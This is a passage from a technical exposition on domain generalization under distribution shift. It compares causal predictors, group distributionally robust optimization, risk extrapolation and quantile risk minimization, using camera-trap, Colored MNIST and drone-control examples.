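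Earlier work had shown that the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case risk when the set includes every intervention on the inputs. In fact, one confounding-removing intervention is enough. Write $\xi=h_1(H,\varepsilon_Y)$ for the part of the label that $f$ does not explain, which has mean zero. The risk of any predictor $f'$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-f'(X))^2\big]+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\xi\,(f(X)-f'(X))\big].$$

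For the causal predictor $f$, the last two terms are zero, so its risk is $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$ under every intervention. Under a confounding-removing intervention, $\xi$ is independent of $X$ and the last term is zero for every predictor, so no predictor has a risk below $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$. Therefore, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than $f$.

If all the interventions are confounding-preserving, some other predictor usually does better than $f$, and a learner that knows $f$ can find it. The learner computes $\xi=Y-f(X)$ for each training example, adds the fertilizer's effect to $X$, and recomputes the label as $f(X)+\xi$ at the new density. The new examples are a sample from the test distribution. The learner can repeat this for every intervention in the set and choose the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk.

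This procedure requires the value of $f$ at the new inputs. Suppose vegetation covered between 20 and 60 percent of the ground at every training camera and covers 90 percent at the new one. If $f$ can be any continuous function, it may take any value at 90 percent without changing the training distribution. Christiansen and colleagues use this fact to prove an impossibility theorem: for any predictor and any number $c$, some model that fits the training data gives the predictor a worst-case risk at least $c$ above the best possible.

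Assuming that $f$ is linear removes the difficulty for interventions on vegetation, but interventions on mowing can bring it back. If the rangers mow more often than they did in training, the effect on vegetation depends on $g$ at a value of $A$ outside the training data. If $g$ can be any continuous function, the vegetation may change by any amount. Every slope except the causal one can then have an arbitrarily large error, but the causal slope is not the best one whenever there is hidden confounding.

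The table summarizes the results. The support of $X$ is the set of inputs that can occur in training.

| What may change | Further assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| $X$, with at least one confounding-removing intervention | None | The causal predictor has the lowest worst-case risk |
| $X$, with unbounded variation in every direction | All predictors are linear | The causal predictor is the only one with the lowest worst-case risk |
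| $X$, within the training support | Well-behaved interventions; the data determine $f$ on the support | Distribution generalization |
| $X$, beyond the training support | As above, and the values of $f$ on the support fix its values everywhere | Distribution generalization |
| $A$ | The data determine $g$ at all old and new values of $A$, and $f$ as in the two rows above | Distribution generalization |
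| $X$, beyond the training support | $f$ can be any continuous function | None |
| $A$, beyond its training values | $f$ is linear, $g$ can be any continuous function, and there is hidden confounding | None |

The first two rows give the best predictor, but a learner can use this result only if the training data determine $f$. They generally do not in a linear model with Gaussian noise, one input and no instrument.

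A limit on how steeply $f$ can rise or fall gives a partial guarantee beyond the support. Suppose the slope of $f$ never exceeds $K$ in magnitude, every test input lies within a distance $\delta$ of the support, and at least one intervention is confounding-removing. Then a predictor that equals $f$ on the support and has the same slope limit has a worst-case risk at most $4\delta^2K^2+4\delta K\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\xi)}$ above the best possible. With $K=1$ and $\operatorname{Var}(\xi)=1$, this bound is 0.44 for $\delta=0.1$ and 8 for $\delta=1$. The guarantee is therefore useful only near the training data, and it requires a known value of $K$.

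### When the set of interventions is wrong

The predictor that is best for a set of interventions may fail outside that set. To see by how much, suppose that $f$ is linear, that $X$ has mean 0 and variance 1 in training, that $\xi$ has variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.5. An intervention adds a constant $c$ to $X$. A linear predictor whose slope exceeds the causal slope by $d$ then has risk

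$$1-d+d^2(1+c^2).$$

| Predictor | $c=0$ | $c=1$ | $c=3$ | $c=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without a shift ($d=0.5$) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 25.75 |
| Best for all shifts from 0 to 1 ($d=0.25$) | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 7.06 |
| Causal ($d=0$) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The predictor in the middle row is better than the causal predictor for shifts up to about 1.7, somewhat beyond the range it was built for. After that, its risk grows with the square of the shift. Christiansen and colleagues prove the general form of this asymmetry for interventions on $X$. If the assumed set of interventions contains the true set, the predictor that is best for the assumed set has a worst-case risk no higher than the causal predictor's. If the true set includes any intervention outside the assumed set, that predictor can do worse than the causal one, and in the linear example there is no limit to how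 much worse.

Both outcomes occur because the causal predictor's risk is constant. Overestimating the set is therefore safer than underestimating it, but it reduces accuracy under the shifts that do occur. When the model is linear and interventions on $A$ have a known maximum strength, anchor regression finds the best compromise, even if the data do not determine the causal predictor.

The causal predictor's constant risk also depends on the assumption that the distribution of $H$ does not change. Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, consider shifts in the hidden confounder. If rainfall becomes more variable, $\operatorname{Var}(\xi)$ grows, and so does the causal predictor's risk. A regression that uses dense vegetation as a predictor of rain can partly compensate. In their simulations, least squares performed better when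 the confounder changed, while the causal solution performed better under large interventions on the recorded variables.

### Uncertainty sets built from the training distributions

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the worst-case risk over an uncertainty set, which can be defined without a causal model. A common choice is a divergence ball, which contains every distribution within a given distance of the training distribution. The ball can include distributions with inputs outside the training support if it uses the Wasserstein distance, but not if it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

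Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that such a ball can lead to overly pessimistic models, because the worst distribution in it may be implausible. They use mixtures of known groups instead, in a method called group DRO or GroupDRO. If each group is a training domain, the uncertainty set contains every distribution $\sum_e q_eP_e$ with nonnegative weights $q_e$ that add up to 1. The risk under a mixture is the weighted average of the risks in the training domains, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term:

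$$\max_{q}\sum_e q_e R^e(f)=\max_e R^e(f).$$

A predictor with a risk of at most 0.2 in every training domain has a risk of at most 0.2 in any mixture of them. GroupDRO therefore emphasizes the domains with the highest loss instead of the largest ones, as *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) explains.

The guarantee concerns true risks, but a learner has access only to training losses. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training examples were blond men. With standard settings, both ERM and GroupDRO fitted the training data almost perfectly, and both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1 percent. Minimizing the largest training loss adds nothing when every training loss is already close to zero. With a strong penalty on large network weights,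 which prevents a perfect fit, worst-group accuracy was 37.8 percent for ERM and 86.7 percent for GroupDRO, while average accuracy was 95.8 percent for ERM and 93.5 percent for GroupDRO.

Mixtures cover changes in the proportions of known domains and nothing else. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, extend the set by allowing negative weights. The weights must still add up to 1, and each must be at least $\lambda_{\min}$, a number that the user chooses. For $m$ training domains, the worst case over this set is

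$$(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R^e(f)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_e R^e(f).$$

With $\lambda_{\min}=0$, this is GroupDRO. A negative $\lambda_{\min}$ gives extra weight to the domain with the highest risk and subtracts a multiple of the other domains' risks, which penalizes differences in risk between domains. Krueger and colleagues call the method minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx).

### What each set contains for two training domains

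Colored MNIST, a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues designed, shows how the sets differ. It consists of handwritten digits in red or green, and the task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. The labels contain random errors, so a predictor that uses only the shape is right at most 75 percent of the time. The color matches the label with probability $p$, which is 0.8 and 0.9 in the two training domains and 0.1 in the test domain.

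A color-based predictor has an error rate of $1-p$. Its error is 0.2 and 0.1 in the training domains, lower than the 0.25 of a shape-based predictor, but 0.9 in the test domain. ERM selects the color-based predictor because its average training error is lower, and GroupDRO also selects it because its maximum training error is only 0.2.

The weights 8 and −7 produce the test domain exactly, since $8\times0.8-7\times0.9=0.1$, so the extrapolated set includes the test domain when $\lambda_{\min}=-7$. A much smaller extrapolation changes the choice of predictor, because the color-based predictor's worst case is $0.2-0.1\lambda_{\min}$, which exceeds 0.25 when $\lambda_{\min}$ falls below −0.5.

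For comparison, we can draw a divergence ball around the pooled training data, where $p=0.85$ if the two domains are equally large. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and by this measure the test domain is 0.75 away from the pooled data. A ball of radius 0.75 includes the test domain, but it also contains every other distribution that results from moving 75 percent of the probability elsewhere, including to examples that a given predictor gets wrong.

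| Uncertainty set | Values of $p$ it includes | Worst-case error, color | Worst-case error, shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures (GroupDRO) | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Extrapolated mixtures, $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Extrapolated mixtures, $\lambda_{\min}=-7$ | 0.1 to 1.6 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Total variation ball, radius 0.75 | 0.1 to 1.0, plus changes of every other kind | 0.90 | 1.00 |

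The ball includes the test domain, but a classifier that uses color still has a lower worst-case error over the ball than one that uses shape. Both do worse than a coin flip, which has an error of 0.5, so the worst-case objective now favors ignoring the image, much as it did when all distributions were allowed.

The extrapolated sets do better because they extend only in directions in which the training domains differ. With two domains the set lies on a line, and with $m$ domains it has at most $m-1$ dimensions. Negative weights can produce values that are not probabilities, such as the $p$ of 1.6 in the third row. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that such a set can include "distributions" with negative probabilities, so MM-REx also guards against some test domains that cannot exist.

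### Equal risks and the causal predictor

For practical use, Krueger and colleagues recommend a simpler variant, V-REx (also written VREx), which penalizes the variance of the training risks:

$$\sum_e R^e(f)+w\operatorname{Var}\big(R^1(f),\ldots,R^m(f)\big).$$

The objective reduces to ERM when the weight $w=0$ (for domains of equal size), and it forces the risks to be equal as $w$ grows. In the example, the color-based predictor's risks add up to 0.3 and have a variance of 0.0025, while the shape-based predictor's risks add up to 0.5 and have no variance. V-REx therefore selects the shape-based predictor once $w$ exceeds 80. Both forms of risk extrapolation may increase the risk in every training domain to make the risks equal.

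On Colored MNIST, V-REx had a test accuracy of 68.7 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for GroupDRO and 17.1 percent for ERM. Krueger and colleagues note, however, that some of these results came from tuning on the test domain. When they tuned only on training domains, V-REx and ERM performed about equally on four benchmark datasets. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the accuracy was 85.8 percent for V-REx and 85.7 percent for ERM.

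Krueger and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with squared error, a predictor with equal risk in every domain must have the causal coefficients under certain conditions. The domains must include three different interventions on each input variable, each of which sets the variable to a fixed value. The inputs must include all direct causes of the label, and the label's noise must stay the same across domains.

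The last condition is essential, as a small model shows. Let $X_1$ be vegetation density, $Y$ the number of animals, and $X_2$ the number of tracks they leave:

$$X_1:=N_1,\qquad Y:=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2:=Y+N_2,$$

with independent noise terms of mean zero and variances $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. The predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ has risk

$$(a+b-1)^2\sigma_1^2+(b-1)^2\sigma_Y^2+b^2\sigma_2^2 .$$

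If the domains differ only in $\sigma_2^2$, because tracks are clearer on some soils, the risks are equal only when $b=0$, and the lowest risk is then at $a=1$, the causal predictor. If they differ only in $\sigma_Y^2$, because animal numbers fluctuate more at some cameras, the risks are equal only when $b=1$, and the lowest risk is then at $a=0$. In this second case, the method predicts animal numbers from tracks alone, so it fails at a camera on bare rock.

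The same weakness appears whenever some domains are harder for reasons that no predictor can remove. If half the photographs from one camera are too blurred to identify, equalizing the risks makes predictions worse for the other cameras without improving them for that one. GroupDRO is less vulnerable because it does not reward a higher risk in an easy domain, but it also concentrates on a domain where little improvement may be possible.

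Bellot and van der Schaar use the same kind of extrapolated set but derive a different penalty, which applies to differences between domains in the gradient of the loss. One value of their extrapolation parameter gives ERM, and a higher value gives the worst case over mixtures. As the parameter grows without limit, the solution approaches the causal predictor, provided that the training domains differ in suitable ways. So choosing an uncertainty set also means choosing how far to move from the best average predictor toward the causal one.

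### Choosing the set

A small uncertainty set may leave out the shift that occurs. In the digits example, a set with $p$ between 0.8 and 0.9 gives a valid guarantee of at most 20 percent error over that set, but the resulting predictor is wrong 90 percent of the time in the test domain. A large set may include the shift but leave only weak predictors, as the coin flip showed. Extrapolated mixtures avoid both problems here because the test domain lies on the line through the two training domains. If new writers formed their digits differently, the relation between shape and label would also change, and no combination of the training domains would include that shift.

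Could the training data at least show which restrictions hold? Vuong and colleagues approach this through necessary and sufficient conditions, which build on their two assumptions described earlier. For a predictor to be optimal in every domain, it is necessary that it be optimal in every training domain. Their theorem lists three additions, any one of which makes this condition sufficient:

- The predictor works from a representation of the input that depends only on the features that cause the label.
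- The training domains together cover every combination of these features with the irrelevant ones, such as every animal against every background.
- The predictor is also optimal on every transformed version of the training data in which the causal features stay the same.

The necessary condition concerns performance on the training domains, where the learner has labels. The three additions are the conditions mentioned earlier that a learner cannot verify from a few training domains. Vuong and colleagues argue that many methods pursue one of these three but violate a necessary condition in the process, for instance by discarding information about the label to make the domains look alike. They offer this as a reason why such methods do not consistently outperform ERM.

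Vuong and colleagues' necessary condition also conflicts with risk extrapolation, which deliberately gives up accuracy in the training domains. The two positions assume different causal models. Vuong and colleagues assume that background features add no information about the label once the causal features are known, so ignoring them does not reduce accuracy. In Colored MNIST, the color follows the noisy label and carries extra information, so the best predictor in each training domain uses it. The same image has different label probabilities in the two training domains, which violates the assumption that these probabilities stay fixed.

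Agreement across the training domains is weaker evidence. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) shows that a predictor can rely on only some of the causes of the label, behave consistently in every training domain, and still fail elsewhere. Suppose vegetation and a nearby water source both attract animals, and water is equally common at all the training cameras. The relation between vegetation and animals then looks stable, but it changes at a camera in a dry region. Holding out a training camera would not expose the problem, because water is just as common there.

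An ecologist can sometimes narrow the set of possible domains, for instance by knowing that the next cameras will be in drier places, but a worst-case objective still needs a sharp boundary between the domains that count fully and those that do not count at all. An exceptionally dry site that turns up once in a thousand installations either determines which predictor is chosen for all the sites or has no influence on the choice.

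## Requiring good performance with high probability

If we know roughly how often exceptionally dry sites occur, we can give them a weight that reflects their rarity. Eastwood and colleagues do this with a probability distribution over domains. They reason that if domains are drawn at random, a predictor's risk in a new domain is also random, so a learner can search for the predictor whose risk stays below the lowest possible threshold with a chosen probability. They call this goal probable domain generalization and the optimization problem quantile risk minimization (QRM). Researchers in control theory and other fields had already relaxed worst-case requirements in the same way.

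### Domains as random draws

This approach keeps the meta-distribution $Q$ from the average-case objective and treats the training domains and the test domain as independent draws from it. For hospitals, Eastwood and colleagues suggest that $Q$ could describe either the candidate hospitals or possible changes to one hospital's setup. Nobody has to specify $Q$ explicitly, because the training domains are a sample from it.

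The restrictions in the previous section limit the kind of change that may occur, for instance by requiring the mechanism behind the label to stay fixed. Eastwood and colleagues argue that such restrictions are hard to justify and impossible to test when nobody knows what drives the shifts. A meta-distribution allows any kind of change, even a camera with reversed labels, as long as such cameras are as common among future domains as among those from which the training sample came. This is also a strong assumption, and Eastwood and colleagues concede that it rarely holds exactly.

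The assumption also weakens the earlier impossibility proofs. In the example with odd and even points, no training domain contained an even point. If the training and test domains are all drawn from the same $Q$, a learner with many training domains will almost certainly see some labeled even points, unless domains containing them are rare.

When a domain $e$ is drawn at random from $Q$, the risk $R^e(f)$ of a fixed predictor $f$ is also random. Its distribution is the predictor's risk distribution, $T_f$. Cameras differ in lighting, vegetation, animals and much else, but $T_f$ reflects only the predictor's risk at each camera, so two cameras with nothing in common count as the same if the predictor has the same risk at both. Each training camera provides one draw from $T_f$, the risk at that camera, which the learner estimates from the camera's labeled photographs.

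### Why leaving out impossible domains changes little

The simplest use of $Q$ is to keep the worst-case objective but count only domains that can occur:

$$\min_f\;\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{e\sim Q}R^e(f),\qquad \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{e\sim Q}R^e(f)=\inf\big\{t\ge 0:\Pr_{e\sim Q}\{R^e(f)\le t\}=1\big\}.$$

This quantity is the essential supremum, the smallest number that the risk stays at or below with probability 1. It differs from the ordinary maximum only by ignoring domains that together have probability zero. If the set of conceivable cameras includes one at the bottom of a lake, the maximum counts the risk there even if nobody will ever install such a camera. The essential supremum ignores that camera if its probability is zero, but counts it if its probability is even one in a billion.

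Eastwood and colleagues prove that the two objectives are the same under mild conditions. If the domains form a discrete list, it is enough that each has positive probability. If they vary continuously, it is enough that the risk changes continuously with the domain and that every small neighborhood of domains has positive probability.

In the continuous case, the essential supremum can equal the maximum risk even though any single domain typically has probability zero. Suppose the domains are rotations of the same images, with every angle equally likely, and a predictor's risk varies continuously with the angle, reaching its maximum of 0.60 at 90 degrees. That exact angle has probability zero, but the risk also exceeds 0.59 throughout some small interval around it, and this interval has positive probability. A bound of 0.59 therefore cannot hold with probability 1. The same argument rules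 out every other number below 0.60, so the essential supremum is 0.60.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) models the variation between domains as a domain-dependent transformation of the inputs, such as a rotation. If the transformation, the predictor and the loss are continuous, the risk is also continuous, and excluding domains of probability zero does not make the objective any less conservative.

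### Allowing a share of the domains to exceed the threshold

Eastwood and colleagues therefore replace the probability 1 with a level $\alpha$ that the user chooses:

$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{e\sim Q}\big\{R^e(f)\le t\big\}\ge\alpha .$$

A predictor generalizes with risk $t$ at level $\alpha$ if its risk is at most $t$ with probability at least $\alpha$ over the draw of a domain. The learner chooses the predictor and the threshold $t$ together. Suppose the dry site has a probability of 0.001. At $\alpha=0.99$, a predictor may fail there completely, provided that the domains where its risk exceeds $t$ have a total probability of at most 0.01. At $\alpha=0.9995$, its risk at the dry site must also be at most $t$.

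For a fixed predictor, the smallest threshold that satisfies the constraint is the $\alpha$-quantile of its risk distribution. The problem therefore has an equivalent form without the constraint:

$$\min_f F^{-1}_{T_f}(\alpha),\qquad F^{-1}_{T_f}(\alpha)=\inf\big\{t:\Pr_{R\sim T_f}\{R\le t\}\ge\alpha\big\}.$$

In finance, where the random number is a loss on a portfolio, this quantile is known as the value at risk.

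A third way to write the quantile connects it to the uncertainty sets of the previous section. It is the smallest worst-case risk over any set $S$ of domains with a total probability of at least $\alpha$:

$$F^{-1}_{T_f}(\alpha)=\min_{S:\,Q(S)\ge\alpha}\;\sup_{e\in S}R^e(f).$$

The best choice of $S$ consists of all the domains in which the risk is at or below the quantile. The user chooses how much probability the uncertainty set must have, and the predictor's risks determine which domains it contains. If the predictor recognizes ocelots by a tree, the set leaves out cameras without that tree, and if it relies on the animal's coat, the set may leave out cameras that take most of their pictures in the dark. The user can choose $\alpha$ without foreseeing either problem.

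The best achievable threshold may still be high. Suppose half of all cameras are like the impala camera in the earlier example and half are like the peccary camera. At any level $\alpha$ above 0.5, $t$ must then be at least 0.20, the lower limit on the risk, because the domains within the threshold must include cameras of both types. At $\alpha=0.5$, a predictor that answers "impala" for every blurred animal can have a threshold close to zero if it is accurate on the other photographs, even though it is wrong about every blurred animal at half of the cameras.

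Unlike the average, a quantile also depends on how the errors are distributed across domains. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) treats the domain as a random variable and calls the mixture of all domains the "average" domain. When the predictor sees only the input, its average risk across domains equals its risk in the average domain. Suppose all cameras have equally many photographs, and a predictor is always right on 90 percent of the cameras and always wrong on the rest. Its average risk is 0.10, and the 0.95-quantile of its risk is 1. Shuffling all the photographs among the cameras would not change the average domain or the average risk, but every camera would then have a risk of about 0.10, so the 0.95-quantile would fall to about 0.10. A learner that receives pooled photographs without camera names can therefore minimize the average risk but not a quantile.

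### What the ends of the scale recover

At $\alpha=1$, the constraint must hold with probability 1, so the objective is the essential supremum of the risk, which is the ordinary worst case under the conditions above. At $\alpha=0.5$, the objective is the median risk. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the median objective is equivalent to the average-case objective if every predictor in the class has equal mean and median risk.

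That condition often fails. Risks are usually bounded below by zero but can be very high in a few domains, which pulls the mean above the median. When Eastwood and colleagues evaluated an ERM model on the 48 test cameras of iWildCam, its mean risk was 1.31 and its median risk was 0.76. Minimizing the median therefore generally differs from minimizing the mean, and it does not limit the risk in the worse half of the domains.

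The effect of $\alpha$ is easiest to see when a predictor's risks are approximately normally distributed across domains, with mean $\mu_f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$. The quantile is then

$$F^{-1}_{T_f}(\alpha)=\mu_f+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\sigma_f,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. The weight on the standard deviation is 0 at $\alpha=0.5$, 1.28 at 0.9 and 2.33 at 0.99. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so the objective rewards predictors for having uneven risks, which is hardly ever desirable.

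As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the weight on the standard deviation of the risks grows without limit. If some predictor has the same risk in every domain, the spread of the chosen predictor's risks must then shrink to zero. V-REx, which penalizes the variance of the training risks, has the same effect when its penalty weight is large. At intermediate settings, a given $\alpha$ corresponds to a different V-REx weight for each predictor, because one method penalizes the standard deviation and the other the variance. Eastwood and colleagues consider $\alpha$ more practical because it is interpretable. A hospital can ask for a bound that holds at 95 percent of sites, but it has no comparable basis for choosing a penalty weight of 80.

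### The level α and the confidence 1−δ

The objective above treats $Q$ as known, but a learner has only a sample of domains and a sample of examples from each. The sample may be unrepresentative, so any guarantee about a trained predictor $\hat f$ and its estimated threshold $\hat t$ involves a second probability:

$$\Pr_{\text{training data}}\Big\{\Pr_{e\sim Q}\big\{R^e(\hat f)\le\hat t\,\big\}\ge\alpha\Big\}\ge 1-\delta .$$

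The inner probability is over the draw of a new domain, and the outer one is over the draw of the training data. Suppose that $\alpha=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$, and that 1,000 teams each sample their own training cameras and train their own predictor. On average, at least 950 teams get a predictor whose risk is within the team's threshold at 90 percent of cameras or more. The others, up to 50 on average, drew misleading training data, and their predictors' risk may exceed the threshold at more than 10 percent of cameras. These teams cannot tell from their training data that it is misleading.

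For one team and one new camera, the probability that the team's training data are good and the new camera is within the threshold is at least $0.95\times0.9=0.855$.

More training data can reduce $\delta$, but the guarantee still covers only a share $\alpha$ of the domains. With unlimited data from every camera in a very large sample, the team could be practically certain of its threshold, but up to 10 percent of cameras could still exceed it. To protect more cameras, the team has to raise $\alpha$, which generally means a different predictor and a higher threshold. The terminology can be confusing because Eastwood and colleagues call $\alpha$ a "confidence level" in the appendix with their formal proof, although the theorem has a separate $\delta$.

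That theorem also distinguishes between two kinds of estimation error. With $m$ training domains and $n$ examples from each, the following holds with high probability over the training data for all predictors in the class at once:

$$F^{-1}_{T_f}(\alpha-\varepsilon_2)\;\le\;\widehat F^{-1}_{T_f}(\alpha)+\varepsilon_1 .$$

The hat marks the quantile that the learner estimates from the training domains. The error $\varepsilon_1$ shrinks as the number of examples per domain grows, while $\varepsilon_2$ shrinks as the number of domains grows. Suppose the estimated 0.9-quantile is 0.30, with $\varepsilon_1=0.02$ and $\varepsilon_2=0.05$. The learner can then conclude that the risk is at most 0.32 in at least 85 percent of domains. Fewer photographs per camera therefore raise the bound on the risk, and fewer cameras reduce the share of cameras for which it is guaranteed to hold. The theorem doesn't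 assume a particular type of shift, such as covariate shift.

Another approach is to fix the threshold in advance and ask how many domains exceed it. *Rural Readiness* (2026) does this with a domain-error rate taken from Dwork and colleagues, defined as the probability that a predictor's error in a new domain is above a chosen threshold $t$. Its guarantee, too, holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training domains. This form would suit a clinic network with a legal limit on error rates, since the limit sets $t$ and the network needs to know how many clinics will exceed it.

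### The price of a higher level in a regression model

Eastwood and colleagues studied how much performance is lost by raising $\alpha$, using the linear model from the previous section, in which vegetation density $X_1$ affects the number of animals $Y$, which in turn affects the number of tracks $X_2$. The noise in $X_1$ has variance 1 and the noise in $Y$ has variance 2 in every domain. Only the variance $s$ of the noise in $X_2$ changes. The causal predictor, which uses vegetation alone, has a risk of 2 at every site. Predicting from tracks alone gives a risk of 1 at a site with $s=1$ and 100 at a site with $s=100$.

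The best predictor at level $\alpha$ follows in three steps.

1. Let $b$ be the weight on tracks and $a$ the weight on vegetation. The risk formula from the previous section contains the term $(a+b-1)^2$, and no other term depends on $a$. It is therefore best to set $a=1-b$, whatever the domain, which leaves a risk of $2(1-b)^2+b^2s$.
2. This risk increases with $s$ (or stays constant if $b=0$). The $\alpha$-quantile of the risk is therefore the risk at $s_\alpha$, the $\alpha$-quantile of $s$, which is $2(1-b)^2+b^2s_\alpha$.
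3. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b=2/(2+s_\alpha)$. The corresponding threshold is $t=2s_\alpha/(2+s_\alpha)$.

To obtain numbers, we need a distribution for $s$. The table below assumes that $\log s$ has a standard normal distribution, so the median of $s$ is 1. (In their simulation, Eastwood and colleagues drew the standard deviation $\sqrt{s}$ from a log-normal distribution with parameters 0 and 0.5. This gives the same distribution for $s$ if 0.5 is the standard deviation of the logarithm.)

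| Predictor | Quantile $s_\alpha$ | Weight $b$ on tracks | Threshold $t$ | Risk at $s=1$ | Risk at $s=100$ | Domains with lower risk than in the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 44.7 | – |
| $\alpha=0.9$ | 3.60 | 0.357 | 1.29 | 0.95 | 13.6 | 26% |
| $\alpha=0.99$ | 10.24 | 0.163 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 4.1 | 4% |
| Causal | – | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 0.09% |

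At the median site, where $s=1$, the causal predictor's risk is three times that of the predictor for $\alpha=0.5$, but at $s=100$ it is about 22 times lower. The predictor for $\alpha=0.9$ lies between the two. Its risk at the median site is 0.95, compared with 0.67 for $\alpha=0.5$, but its risk at $s=100$ is more than two thirds lower.

Each step toward the causal predictor benefits fewer sites (last column). Moving from $\alpha=0.5$ to 0.9 lowers the risk at about a quarter of the sites and raises it at the rest. Moving from 0.99 to the causal predictor lowers the risk at fewer than one site in a thousand and raises the risk at the median site from 1.43 to 2.

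The worst-case objective nevertheless selects the causal predictor. Since $s$ has no upper limit here, giving tracks any weight, however small, makes the worst-case risk unlimited. The essential supremum leads to the same choice because very large values of $s$ have low but nonzero probability. The worst-case objective would still be conservative if $s$ could never exceed 100. The best weight on tracks would then be 0.02, and the risk at the median site would be 1.92, hardly better than that of the causal predictor.

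Setting $\alpha=0.5$ need not reproduce the average case. In this model, the mean of $s$ is about 1.65, well above its median of 1, so the predictor with the lowest average risk has a weight of 0.548 on tracks, which is the best weight at $\alpha\approx0.69$.

A simulation by Eastwood and colleagues agrees with this algebra. They trained predictors at several levels $\alpha$ on 1,000 domains with 200,000 examples each. At each quantile of the test risk, the predictor trained for that level had the lowest risk. The predictors' weights approached those of the causal predictor as $\alpha$ approached 1. With fewer training domains, the quantile estimates were less accurate.

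Under the assumed distribution, only about two sites in a million have a value of $s$ as high as 100, where the causal predictor has a clear advantage. The predictor for $\alpha=0.99$ has a lower risk than the causal one wherever $s$ is below about 22. An ecologist who prefers the causal predictor must either consider large errors at the few sites above that value far more harmful than their size suggests, or doubt that very noisy sites are as rare as the assumed distribution implies.

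## What probabilistic guarantees gain in other fields, and what they cost to compute

Eastwood and colleagues support their approach partly by citing control theory and smoothed analysis, a way of explaining why some algorithms run fast in practice, as fields where replacing worst-case guarantees with high-probability ones reduced both conservatism and computational difficulty. A relaxation can bring one of these benefits without the other.

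### The scenario approach in control

Suppose an engineer must choose three settings for a delivery drone's controller. The drone must stay close to its planned path, but the wind and the parcel's weight vary. A worst-case design must meet this requirement under every possible combination of wind and weight, so a single rare gust can determine the settings. A chance constraint requires only that the drone stay close to its path with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Such constraints date back at least to 1958, when Charnes, Cooper and Symonds used them to plan the supply of heating oil.

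Chance constraints are difficult to handle directly. To know which settings satisfy one, the engineer needs the exact probability distribution of the conditions, as *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) points out. The scenario approach replaces this distribution with a sample. The engineer draws $N$ independent conditions $w^{(1)},\ldots,w^{(N)}$ and solves

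$$\min_{\theta}\;c^{\top}\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(\theta,w^{(i)})\le 0,\quad i=1,\ldots,N .$$

Here $\theta$ holds the $d$ settings, $c^{\top}\theta$ is the quantity to minimize, such as energy use, and $g(\theta,w)\le0$ means that the drone meets the requirement in condition $w$. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) lists the usual assumptions: the permitted settings form a closed convex set, $g$ is convex in $\theta$ for each condition $w$, and the sampled problem always has exactly one solution. In a convex problem, every local minimum is also a global one, so standard software can solve the problem efficiently.

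The solution $\hat\theta_N$ meets the requirement in all $N$ sampled conditions, but it may fail in others. Let $V(\hat\theta_N)$ be the probability that it fails in a new condition. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that

$$\Pr\big\{V(\hat\theta_N)>\varepsilon\big\}\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

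The probability on the left is over the draw of the $N$ conditions. The sum on the right is the probability of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $N$ flips of a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$. In domain generalization, $1-\varepsilon$ corresponds to the level $\alpha$ and the right-hand side to $\delta$.

For the drone, $d=3$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $N=61$, the three terms of the sum are about 0.002, 0.011 and 0.037, which add up to 0.049. After 61 sampled conditions, the engineer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the drone will meet the requirement in at least 90 percent of new conditions. Reducing the chance of being wrong from one in twenty to one in a million takes 183 conditions, three times as many. Reducing the tolerated failure rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, at the original confidence, takes 628. Raising confidence therefore requires far fewer extra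 samples than lowering the failure rate. The bound holds for any distribution of wind and weight, and it would be the same if a hundred other factors varied too.

A simpler result about the average failure rate shows why the number of settings matters. In a convex problem with $d$ variables, at most $d$ of the sampled constraints determine the solution, and dropping any other constraint leaves it unchanged. If the solution from the first $N$ conditions fails in a newly drawn one, the new condition must be one of the at most $d$ that determine the solution for all $N+1$. Each of the $N+1$ draws is equally likely to be among these, so the probability of failure is at most $d/(N+1)$, or 3/62 for the drone.

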